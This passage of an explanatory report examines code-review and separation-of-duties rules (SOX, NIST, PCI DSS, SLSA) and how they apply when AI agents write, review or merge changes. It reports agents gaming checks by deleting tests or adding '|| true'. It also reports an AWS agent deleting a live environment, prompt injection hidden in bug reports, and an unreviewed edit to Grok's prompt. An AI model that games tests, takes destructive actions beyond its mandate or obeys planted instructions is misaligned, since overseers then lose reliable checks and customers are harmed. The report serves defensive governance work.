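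Financial audits extend to code because computers produce the figures. If software calculates every fee, the company's reported revenue is only as reliable as that calculation. An auditor who tests it in March learns little about December if a developer could have changed it unnoticed in June. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors under the Act, included controls over program changes and access to programs among the general computer controls that support the accounts in its 2004 standard. Under the standard that replaced it in 2007, an auditor can rely on an earlier year's test of an automated calculation if the controls over program changes still work and the calculation has not changed.

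Convention mostly determines what auditors then ask for. Typically they take a list of the year's changes, pick a few dozen, and ask who requested, tested, approved and released each one. They also compare the list of people who can write code with the list of people who can release it, and ask about anyone on both. The company may be able to answer by showing that its repository blocks unapproved changes, no matter who tries to release them.

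NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies that many companies also use, leaves most of the choices to the organisation. Under control AC-5, an organisation identifies which duties need separating and sets people's access accordingly. Under CM-3, it decides which kinds of change to control, reviews and approves or rejects them with security and privacy in mind, and keeps records. CM-5 covers restrictions on who can make changes, including who can merge them. None of the three bars authors from approving their own changes. An optional addition to CM-5 requires two people to authorise selected changes, but NIST leaves it out of its standard sets of controls, even the set for high-risk systems.

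In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls on behalf of its customers. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, design, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. Involving a second person is one way to do this, but the criterion does not mention one.

Kosli's *Code Review*, the internal policy of a company that sells compliance software, shows how a company turns general standards into specific rules. It cites AC-5 as the reason that authors can't review their own code, and CC8.1 as the reason for peer approval. An auditor would probably accept both readings, but they are Kosli's choices. When developers complain that "the auditors" insist on two approvals, the rule may likewise be their own company's choice, because the auditor in a SOC 2 examination tests the controls that the company says it has. A company that promises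 two approvals and sometimes gets only one has not followed its own control, even if promising one would have satisfied the criterion.

### The card industry's rule

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data. Version 4.0.1 was still current when the council began collecting comments for the next version. Organisations must review their custom software for security weaknesses before releasing it. If people do the review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

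A manual review takes three people, but requiring one approval on a GitHub branch ensures only two, the author and a reviewer. The third could approve the release, but GitHub's release settings don't check whether that person also reviewed the code, so the company has to keep reviewers and release approvers separate itself.

The three-person rule applies only to manual review, and the standard also allows automated review. A company that scans all its code with a tool could meet the review requirement without anyone reading a diff. It would still need to document approval for each change and separate roles so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". The guidance on that separation gives both traditional reasons for it, preventing error and preventing fraud.

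In small companies, the standard allows one person to hold several roles if other procedures keep them accountable. Its example is a developer who has an administrator's account for development and a separate, ordinary account for production (the systems that customers use). Separate accounts limit the damage the developer can do in production, but they don't give anyone else a reason to read the code.

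Assessors check this by reading the company's procedures, interviewing staff and tracing recent changes back to their records. The records prove that somebody approved a change, but it is harder to establish whether that person read it. The guidance acknowledges that reviewing is tiring and advises companies to keep reviews small, watch reviewers' workloads and use checklists. It also suggests looking for backdoors. But the standard exists to protect card data, so a reviewer could satisfy it without noticing that refunds are rounded incorrectly. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor would care about the rounding if the sums were large enough to affect the accounts.

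### SLSA's four source levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary set of guidelines for judging whether someone could have tampered with the software you use. In November, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a Source Track covering how organisations write, review and store code. SLSA's *Source* divides the track into four levels, each including the ones before it. The last column below applies these levels to the developer who wants to skim fees.

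| Level | What it requires | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git | Merge the skim alone, then rewrite the history to hide it |
| 2 | Preserve the history, with evidence of who changed what and when | Merge the skim alone and hope that nobody looks |
| 3 | Have the repository enforce the organisation's own rules without a break | Merge the skim alone, if those rules don't require an approval |
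| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | Find an accomplice, or get the skim past an honest reviewer |

The repository issues a signed summary that users can check to see which level each version meets. The list of values for that summary stops at Level 3, apparently because nobody updated it.

SLSA lists a real example of the threat in the last column. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency service, added code that redirected other people's money to the contractor. According to SLSA, review by two people could have caught the attack.

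Level 4 requires *two-party review*. A change written by a trusted person, meaning someone the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, must be reviewed by another trusted person. An outsider's change must be reviewed by two trusted people. If one were enough, a maintainer could open an account under another name, submit a malicious change from it and approve the change themselves. GitHub's basic setting requires the same number of approvals whoever the author is, so an open-source project that requires one approval would meet the rule for maintainers' changes but not for outsiders' changes. Requiring two approvals would fix this, but every change a maintainer writes would then involve three people.

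### The gaps each condition closes

Requiring approval is useless if developers can bypass the pull request, so the first setting to turn on is the one that blocks direct edits to the protected branch. The remaining conditions deal with less obvious ways to bypass review.

*The approval must cover the final version.* This stops authors from changing approved code without another review. An earlier draft of SLSA left this condition out because it would reduce productivity. If a fifth of the payment company's 5,000 yearly changes need a small edit after approval, and each takes 10 minutes to review again, the condition adds about 167 hours of review a year, plus the authors' waiting time. The extra review time is modest compared with the 2,500 hours the company already spends on review.

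Cancelling approvals after an edit closes most of this gap. But a reviewer with write access can add the skim to a colleague's pull request and then approve it, because GitHub's ban on self-approval covers only the person who opened the pull request. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the latest editor, which prevents this. Kosli has the same rule for its staff.

An author can also hide malicious code in a branch's history by adding it in one commit and removing it in the next. The pull request's overall diff doesn't show the code, but once the commits are merged, someone can still retrieve and run the malicious version. GitHub can automatically combine a pull request's commits into one when merging, which keeps the intermediate versions out of the branch's history.

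Very busy repositories can't apply the condition literally. In SLSA's example, a team merges 60 changes an hour, so the shared code stays the same for only about a minute. Such teams collect approved changes on a temporary branch and merge them together, which produces a version that no reviewer has seen. SLSA allows this if the repository certifies that the result contains the approved changes and nothing else.

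*The approval must be for one branch.* A reviewer might let a developer switch off the fraud checks in a demonstration version of the software that uses imaginary money, but the same edit would be dangerous in the live version. On GitHub, an approval belongs to a single pull request, so moving the edit to the live branch normally requires a new pull request and a new approval, if the live branch is also protected. SLSA makes an exception for routine automatic merges, such as copying the main branch to prepare a release.

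The reviewer must be able to read the change. A text diff of a photograph is meaningless, so SLSA expects the repository to display the picture and any data embedded in it. Reviewers could not have understood the compressed test files that hid the xz backdoor, however the repository displayed them. A team can refuse such files unless they come with instructions for recreating them.

*Enforcement must be unbroken.* An administrator could switch off the approval requirement, add the skim and switch the requirement back on a minute later. Under SLSA, any version that enters the branch during the lapse breaks the control's continuity, and the organisation has to restart its claim from a later version. The new claim doesn't cover earlier code, so the skim could remain in a branch that again qualifies for Level 4. To catch it, somebody has to notice the gap in the dates and ask what happened.

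Preventing administrators from bypassing the rules is better than detecting it afterwards, and SLSA recommends two GitHub settings for this. One applies the rules to administrators too. The other sets the rules for the whole organisation, so the administrator of a single repository can't change them. Someone still controls the organisation's settings, and GitHub's staff control GitHub itself, so at some point the company has to rely on logs and on requiring two people for administrative actions.

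Two-party review doesn't require either person to understand the code. GitHub's *code owners* feature, which resembles Google's rule, partly fills this gap. A file in the repository lists the owners, and the branch can require approval from an owner of every part that a change affects. For example, the fee calculation might belong to three developers who know the contracts. The list needs an owner too, because otherwise a developer could first get a friendly colleague to approve adding a name to it.

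Exceptions to the rules deserve suspicion because attackers can exploit them. SLSA describes a company that exempts documentation from review, with documentation defined as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker submits a malicious program named help.md, and nobody reviews it. SLSA advises abolishing such exceptions. That seems right for exceptions based on file names, since the author of a change chooses the names.

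SLSA has no remedy for reviewers who approve without reading, or for malicious code that looks like an honest mistake. Its only suggestion against collusion is to use more reviewers or more senior ones, which has diminishing returns.

### An edit to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, answered X users' unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it reads a user's message. xAI said the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that the company's existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

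xAI did not name the person or explain how they got around the review. Perhaps they had an administrator's exemption. Or perhaps they edited the prompt on the live system, in which case a protected branch would have made no difference, because it controls only what enters the repository. To close that route, the live system has to refuse any prompt that doesn't come from the branch. Either way, xAI had a rule that at least one person could ignore, and SLSA's Level 3 exists to turn such rules into something the system enforces.

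xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the checks would prevent another unreviewed edit, and xAI gave no details of them. The other two measures would help people notice one sooner.

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that in February an employee, without asking anyone for confirmation, had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could see the prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after they complained. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". Publicity led to a quick correction, but it did not stop the employee or whoever edited the prompt three months later.

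In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. PolitiFact reported that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. If those instructions contributed, as PolitiFact suggested, enforcing the review rule would not have helped, because this time the company itself had made the edit.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, it began installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

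That server still had Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When the first orders for the new service arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg should have stopped each time it finished filling a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not tested it again. In 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, as NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records.

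A reviewer might have questioned reusing the switch, but the new code worked as Knight intended wherever the technician installed it, so reviewers could have approved every line without preventing the accident. Rules about who may merge code don't cover installation, where this mistake happened. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that no second technician did. The SEC thought "a simple double-check" could have revealed that the technician had missed a server.

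In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw objected to this way of reading accidents. He argued that a regulator's list of broken rules doesn't explain why the people involved thought their precautions were good enough, and that a company needs to know this to prevent the next accident. Review doesn't guarantee safety either. Nancy Leveson, whose experiment on separately written programs appeared earlier, told an SEC meeting about a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's code in 1992. The committee found worrying gaps even though NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining the code.

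Allspaw is right that a second technician might have missed the server too, especially after hearing from the first that all eight were done. But the SEC claimed only that a check could have worked, and this mistake was unusually easy to find. Even a short program could have compared the version on each server and reported that one was different.

Other protections would have helped whatever the cause. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop the trading. An automatic stop at even 10 times that limit would have prevented most of the loss.

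### Emergency changes

During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse, because the old Power Peg code then responded to the switch on those servers too. Allspaw pointed out that many engineers would try going back to the last working version. A colleague might have prevented the mistake by asking what the old code would do with the new orders, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so a five-minute discussion would have cost about $50 million.

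Standards generally allow for urgent changes. The notes to CC8.1 include a process for authorising, testing and approving emergency changes, and the company decides the details. In a common arrangement, the person on duty can merge and release a fix alone, then records the reason and has a colleague review the fix the next working day.

Whether to wait for a review before releasing an urgent fix depends on how much damage the bug does in the meantime and how much a bad fix would cost. Suppose a bug at the payment company does $3,000 of harm an hour at two in the morning, and waking a colleague and getting a review takes 20 minutes. Waiting costs $1,000. If, as assumed earlier, 10% of changes are defective and a reviewer stops 60% of those, review lowers the chance of releasing a bad fix by six percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile if a bad fix would cost more than about $17,000. The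 threshold is probably lower in practice, since tired people in a hurry write more defective code.

Reviewing a change after it is merged keeps some of the deterrent effect, because the author knows that somebody will read it. It is less effective against mistakes, which reach customers before the review. It works only if authors can't avoid it, so the repository should automatically report every emergency merge to someone other than the author. Giving the people on duty permission to bypass the rule is safer than letting them switch it off, because a bypass leaves the rule in force for everyone else.

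SLSA's two-party clause has no emergency exception for people. A company that merges an urgent fix on one person's authority interrupts its claim to Level 4, so avoiding an interruption requires two people on call. Many small teams will reasonably prefer the interruption to that heavy burden. They should still count their emergency merges, because a colleague can examine five a year closely, but 500 would mean that developers have found a quicker way to merge.

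### Approval by outside boards

After an accident like Knight's, companies are tempted to add more approvals. Many large companies have a *change advisory board*, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team who meet regularly to approve releases. The strongest evidence against such boards comes from DORA, a Google research group that surveys people who work in software.

For its 2019 report, DORA surveyed about 1,000 people and sorted them into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach customers, how often changes failed and how quickly service recovered. Respondents who needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

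The lowest group made up only 12% of respondents. If half of all respondents had needed outside approval, and they were 2.6 times as likely as the others to be in the lowest group, about 17% of them would have been in it, compared with 7% of the others. Most organisations with boards would still have performed better than the lowest group.

A board could slow a company down without making it safer. The payment company merges about 96 changes a week, so a board that met for two hours every week would have 75 seconds for each. Its members would judge a summary rather than read the code, as a colleague on the team does. Waiting can also make the changes riskier. Kosli warns that delays lead developers to combine their work into larger changes, which reviewers read less well.

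DORA recommends that companies keep separation of duties by having a colleague on the same team review each change before it is merged, recording the approval in the company's tools, and using automated tests to catch what they can. A board can then concentrate on coordinating teams and improving the process. This arrangement should satisfy the texts behind most audits. NIST mentions boards as an example of how to control changes but doesn't require one, and neither CC8.1 nor section 404 mentions them. PCI DSS is the exception, because a company that relies on manual review needs a third person, though not a committee, to approve the release.

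The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance. Companies may create a board because their releases keep failing, and banks and government agencies may have both boards and old software that is hard to change. Part of the result is also almost inevitable, since two of the four measures concern speed and waiting for a meeting takes time. The finding about failures avoids that problem, but respondents estimated their own failure rates, and a survey of this size could miss a modest benefit, particularly if boards mainly review the riskiest changes. The survey also didn't measure fraud, so it doesn't show whether an outside approver deters a thief whose colleagues are willing to help.

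## When an AI agent writes the change

The card industry's standard forbids authors to review their own code, and GitHub does not count an author's approval of their own pull request. Both rules are based on the assumption that the author is a person. An *AI agent* is a language model that edits files, runs commands and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction. Suppose a developer at the payment company asks an agent to fix refunds that are being rounded the wrong way. Twenty minutes later, the agent opens a pull request with new code and new tests. The developer is the *requester*, the person who gave the agent the task, and wrote none of the code. The company has to decide whether this developer may approve the change.

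### One party or two

If the agent counts as the author of a change, the person who requested it can review it like a colleague's work. But the agent may instead be a tool that the requester used to write the change, just as programmers write software that a compiler translates for them. In that case, someone else would need to review it. The two reasons for requiring a second person lead to different conclusions about who the author is.

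Under the incentive argument, the developer who requests a change and the agent that writes it count as one party. A developer who wants to skim fees could ask the agent to round every fee down and post the remainder to a particular internal account, which sounds like ordinary bookkeeping. If the developer may also approve the change, one person can complete the whole process. The developer also doesn't have to share the money, as they might with a colleague who helped. The agent may refuse a plainly criminal request, but a developer who knows the code can divide the theft into innocent-looking tasks or add the last line by hand.

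The fallibility argument is more favourable to having the requester review the agent's code. The requester did not write the code, so they are less likely to see what they intended instead of what is there. They may well notice a wrong index or a missing case, but not their own misreading of the contract, because the agent will have written code and tests to match it.

Suppose that 100 of the agent's changes are defective. Half of the defects are the agent's own slips and half come from the requester's misunderstandings, and any reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes they don't share. If only the requester reviews the changes, they catch 30 slips and no misunderstandings, so 70 defective changes get through. If only a colleague reviews them, 40 get through. If both review them and miss slips independently, 28 get through. The requester's review therefore helps, but it can't replace the colleague's.

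When a colleague does approve the change, the requester needs either an accomplice or a reviewer who misses the theft, as before agents existed. But the colleague may be the first person to read the change. Developers who write a change by hand have some idea of what is in it, whereas a requester can forward an agent's pull request without opening the diff. If that happens in the example, 40 defective changes get through instead of 28, and the colleague has nobody to ask why the code works as it does.

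### Whose account the agent uses

Repositories apply their rules to accounts, so a lot depends on which account the agent uses.

Many agents run on the developer's own computer with the developer's login. The pull request appears under the developer's name, so GitHub correctly prevents the developer from approving it, but the records don't show that an agent was involved. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, warns customers that GitHub cannot detect when an agent is using a person's credentials.

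An agent that uses a developer's login also gets the developer's other permissions. With a reviewer's login, it could approve a colleague's pull request, and the history would show the reviewer's name on code that no second person had read. Charlie Labs advises customers to protect people's credentials, to allow only humans on the team that must approve changes to the branch, and not to give agents administrator rights or permission to bypass the rules.

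A separate account for the agent makes the records more accurate but creates a loophole. Suppose the company creates an account called fee-agent. A developer tells the agent what to write, and the agent opens the pull request under fee-agent. Because the author and approver are different accounts, the developer's approval counts and the developer can merge. An auditor would see two names on the change, even though the same person directed and approved it.

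GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists an option to require approval from someone other than whoever made the latest edit. If the requester made that edit by hand on the agent's branch, someone else must approve the change. If the requester only gave the agent instructions, the option doesn't stop them from approving it, because the latest edit came from the agent's account.

GitHub has dealt with the reverse problem, in which a developer writes a change and a script approves the pull request. Developers could do this through GitHub Actions, its service for running scripts automatically. GitHub introduced a setting to stop those approvals from counting, but allowed them by default so as not to break existing workflows (GitHub, 2022).

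The payment company could require two approvals for everything fee-agent writes, so that at least one comes from somebody other than the requester. Or it could write an automated check that looks up who gave the agent its task and blocks the merge until someone else approves. GitHub can make such a check compulsory, but unless an administrator specifies which app the result must come from, anyone with write access, including the developer or the agent, could mark the check as passed. *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, a similar proposal on GitLab's issue tracker, said that GitLab had no built-in way to require more human review when an agent submits the code.

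### GitHub's rule for Copilot

GitHub can identify which developer assigns a task to its own agent, Copilot, and can therefore apply a rule to that developer. Copilot edits the code on a branch and opens a draft pull request. GitHub records Copilot as the author of the edits and the developer as co-author. Copilot cannot mark the pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

Under GitHub's current rule, described in *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change can approve the pull request, but that approval does not count towards the number the branch requires, so somebody else has to approve it. This rule was in place by the spring of 2026. In July 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, requesters could not approve these pull requests at all. Both rules require approval from someone else, but the current one lets requesters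 record that they have read the code.

The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals, because the requester can merge without one. It covers work that Copilot starts on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes those pull requests to the person who set up the automation, and that person can't approve them.

GitHub's rule is less clear when a second person also instructs the agent. Anyone with write access can direct Copilot's later edits by commenting on the pull request. Suppose one developer requests the refund fix, and another comments that Copilot should also post the remainder to a certain account, then approves the result. GitHub describes the rule as applying to the user who asked Copilot to *create* the pull request. If it works as described, the second developer's approval counts, although GitHub also lists people who request changes as co-authors.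 A human author would probably have asked what the account was for. Reviewers who give an agent new instructions should leave the approval to someone else.

In August 2026, GitHub had to deal with pull requests that had no single requester. Copilot can now work from a conversation in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. In a direct message it acts with the permissions of the requester's GitHub account, but in a group chat, where everyone can contribute instructions, it opens the pull request under the app's identity. GitHub (2026) announced that administrators could require one more approval than usual for these pull requests, so a repository that normally requires two would require three.

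GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* says the extra approval is on by default in repositories that use rulesets, GitHub's grouped branch rules, and already require at least one approval, although the announcement makes it sound like something administrators must turn on. If the payment company normally requires one approval, a developer who steered the agent can give only one of the two now needed. The second approver might still come from the same conversation and share the same wrong idea about refunds. The setting covers only the Teams integration, so the company would have to make its own arrangements for fee-agent.

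### Which pairs satisfy two-party review

Level 4 of SLSA, the supply-chain guidelines, requires two trusted people to agree to every change, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. SLSA defines a *trusted person* as a human, so an agent cannot be one of the two, whichever account it uses. SLSA does not specify who the uploader is when someone asks an agent to open a pull request, so the table below is partly interpretation.

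| Account that opens the pull request | Who approves | Two-party review? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | The requester | No |
| The agent's | One colleague | Only if the requester counts as the uploader |
| The agent's | The requester and one colleague | Yes |
| The agent's | Two colleagues | Yes |
| The requester's | One colleague | Yes on paper, even if the requester never read the code |
| The requester's | Another agent | No |

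The last row would fail even if a repository's administrators had let Copilot's approvals count, an option described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

GitHub's rule for Copilot produces the second row when a branch requires one approval. Counting the requester as the uploader is reasonable if they have read the finished code and marked it as ready for review. It is harder to justify if they only described the task, because SLSA requires two people to agree to the final version. In other respects, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. For example, it doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's code until a person allows it, though administrators can turn this off. Under SLSA's rules, an outsider's change needs two trusted reviewers. To be safe, a company can ask the requester to approve as well, but GitHub won't enforce this because it doesn't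 count that approval.

SLSA also allows for *trusted robots*, which are automated systems that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase no single person can influence. An organisation may exempt a trusted robot from a rule permanently, for instance by letting it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the libraries a project uses.

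On a literal reading of the definition, a coding agent such as Copilot could count as a trusted robot, because a developer at the payment company can't alter its code. But what an agent writes depends heavily on its prompt, whereas Dependabot's code largely determines what it proposes, and nobody can prompt it to add code that skims fees. If the prompt is treated like a conventional robot's code, an agent that follows one person's prompt is open to the influence that the definition excludes, and so is not a trusted robot. SLSA does not address this question.

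An agent could come closer if it ran only on fixed instructions, approved by two people and stored in a protected branch. It would still read other text while working, including bug reports, where a stranger could hide instructions. GitHub reduces this risk by removing hidden characters from the text it passes to Copilot and by making automations ignore events from people without write access unless the owner chooses otherwise.

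Exemptions for agents can also be broader than administrators intend. Copilot previously could not sign its commits, so GitHub disabled it in repositories that required signatures. GitHub later let administrators exempt it from chosen rulesets instead (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). A ruleset can contain several rules, so an administrator exempting Copilot from signing should check that the same ruleset does not also require approval. GitHub now signs Copilot's commits, so exemptions granted because it could not sign can probably be removed.

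### What an agent gains by passing the tests

The chance of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee from stealing. An agent has no salary to lose. The company can stop using it, but there is little reason to think this prospect affects how it handles a refund calculation.

An agent's behaviour depends largely on how its underlying model was trained. In one common method, developers give the model many programming tasks, run tests on the results and reinforce whatever behaviour made the tests pass. Correct code makes the tests pass, but so does code that handles only the tested cases, and so does deleting a failing test, unless the developers prevent it. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's employees, who neglected the work that nobody measured, a model can learn to neglect what the tests don't check, without any intention to deceive.

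GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide from May 2026, warns that when automated checks fail, some agents remove the tests, skip a check or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes it report success even when tests fail. The guide gives no figures for how often this happens. It advises reviewers to look at changes to the checks before any other code, and to block any change that weakens them unless it is explicitly justified.

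The guide also warns about code that passes every test and is still wrong, such as code that omits a permission check in a case the tests don't cover. It recommends following the most important path through the code from input to output, trying zero, maximum and empty values. It also recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. For the refund fix, that would show that the test can detect the original fault, but not that the agent and the requester had understood the contract.

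A company can also require different approvers for different parts of a change. For example, the payment company could require the finance team to approve any edit to its existing refund tests. The agent could propose edits to these tests, which the new code has to pass, but neither it nor its requester could weaken them without that approval.

Review can still block an agent's bad code, but the agent can keep trying. If it submits three versions with the same underlying mistake in different forms, and the reviewer misses the mistake 40% of the time, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for mistakes that the reviewer can explain, since the agent will usually correct those. It is more realistic when the reviewer has only a vague sense that something is wrong and is getting tired.

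Penalties still work on the requester, who gets the credit for the finished task. But the requester can now blame the agent, which makes it easier to explain away a skim that looks like a rounding mistake. Good records weaken this excuse. Each commit Copilot makes links to the log of the session that produced it, so an investigator could read what the developer asked for. If the developer ran an agent on their own computer, the company may have no such log.

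### Who answers for the code

Open-source projects have mostly responded to agents by making a person answerable for each contribution. The Linux kernel's rules for AI coding assistants forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can legally make the statement that line represents. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licensing is acceptable, sign off the patch and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the agent and the model.

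Under the AI tools policy of LLVM, a project that produces compilers and related tools, the contributor is always the author. Contributors must read and review what a tool has generated before asking anyone else to, and must label contributions that contain substantial amounts of generated content. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, went further in 2024 and banned contributions made with AI tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

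If the requester is the author, they can't also be the independent reviewer, so Linux and LLVM reach much the same position as GitHub. They also require the requester to read the code first, which GitHub's rule leaves optional. In the earlier example, that reading reduced defective changes reaching customers from 40 to 28.

These rules all depend on honesty. Neither a sign-off nor an approval proves that someone read the code, and maintainers often can't tell from a diff whether an agent wrote it. Gentoo's ban is the hardest to enforce, since a contributor who breaks it has good reason to hide it. Disclosure is useful because reviewers then know to look for weakened tests. But fewer people will disclose an agent's help if doing so brings slower and more suspicious reviews.

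Holding the requester responsible is also fair only if they had the time and means to check the agent's work. Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times* was partly about this.

### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which meant removing a live system and building it again. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland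 China.

The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Employees said the same was true of another incident, involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

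Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon also said that it had received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

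The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened in December. Amazon does not dispute in its published reply that the engineer could proceed without a second approval. AWS afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers use, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also mentions staff training. These remedies suggest that the lack of a second person played some part.

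Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system by hand, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service, and a company may rely on that hesitation without knowing it. Permissions that are tolerable for careful people can be too broad for an agent that inherits them. There is no good evidence about how often this happens. Amazon said it had not seen more mistakes with AI tools than without them.

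Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have added a second person either. It goes to the engineer using Kiro, so the requester alone approves the agent's action, as in the first row of the table. The request does guard against surprises if the engineer reads it.

The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer in the new peer review, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Both details affect how much the review helps. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access, an agent that inherits it could do anything the engineer can, and the colleague would never see the instruction to delete the system. For the most destructive actions, the second person needs to approve the action itself.

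### Disputed reports of senior sign-off

A second dispute, about Amazon's retail site, followed in March 2026. The site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the *Financial Times* had reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off such changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement.

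Amazon said in its published reply that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* had seen two versions of the briefing, and that the later one no longer included the reference to AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" when engineers release changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, described a 90-day "code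 safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them.

If that last report is accurate, Amazon's denial could still be literally true. Worries about AI tools may have helped prompt the rule, but it would apply to every change on certain systems, whether or not the engineer used those tools.

Requiring two reviews on critical systems would also be a better rule than requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, because it applies no matter who or what wrote the change. Senior sign-off depends on engineers admitting that they used AI, and gives junior staff a reason not to. It exempts senior engineers, whose agents make mistakes too. In the one incident that Amazon connected to AI, the agent wrote no code, so a rule about AI-written code might have missed it.

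Either rule needs reviewers, and Amazon had announced some 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine, the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accused Amazon of cutting staff, pressing those who remained to use AI, and then blaming them for not supervising it properly.

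## When an AI reviews, approves or merges the change

A company with more changes than its reviewers can handle can give some of the reviewing to AI. At the payment company, a second AI could review the refund fix minutes after the first one opened the pull request. Depending on its permissions in the repository, an AI reviewer may only comment, or it may also block a change, approve it or merge it.

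### Four powers

The power organisations most often give an AI is to comment on changes. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates the scale in its title. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a similar service that uses several agents to examine each pull request. A comment alone can't let a bad change in, but a colleague who sees that the AI found nothing may read the change less carefully.

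AI reviews can also block merges at Anthropic. The team behind Claude Code, its coding agent, can't merge a change until someone has fixed each finding or closed its discussion with a reason, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's own account. A mistaken block delays a good change without letting a bad one in. If the change's author may supply the reason, though, the block only requires the author to respond to each finding.

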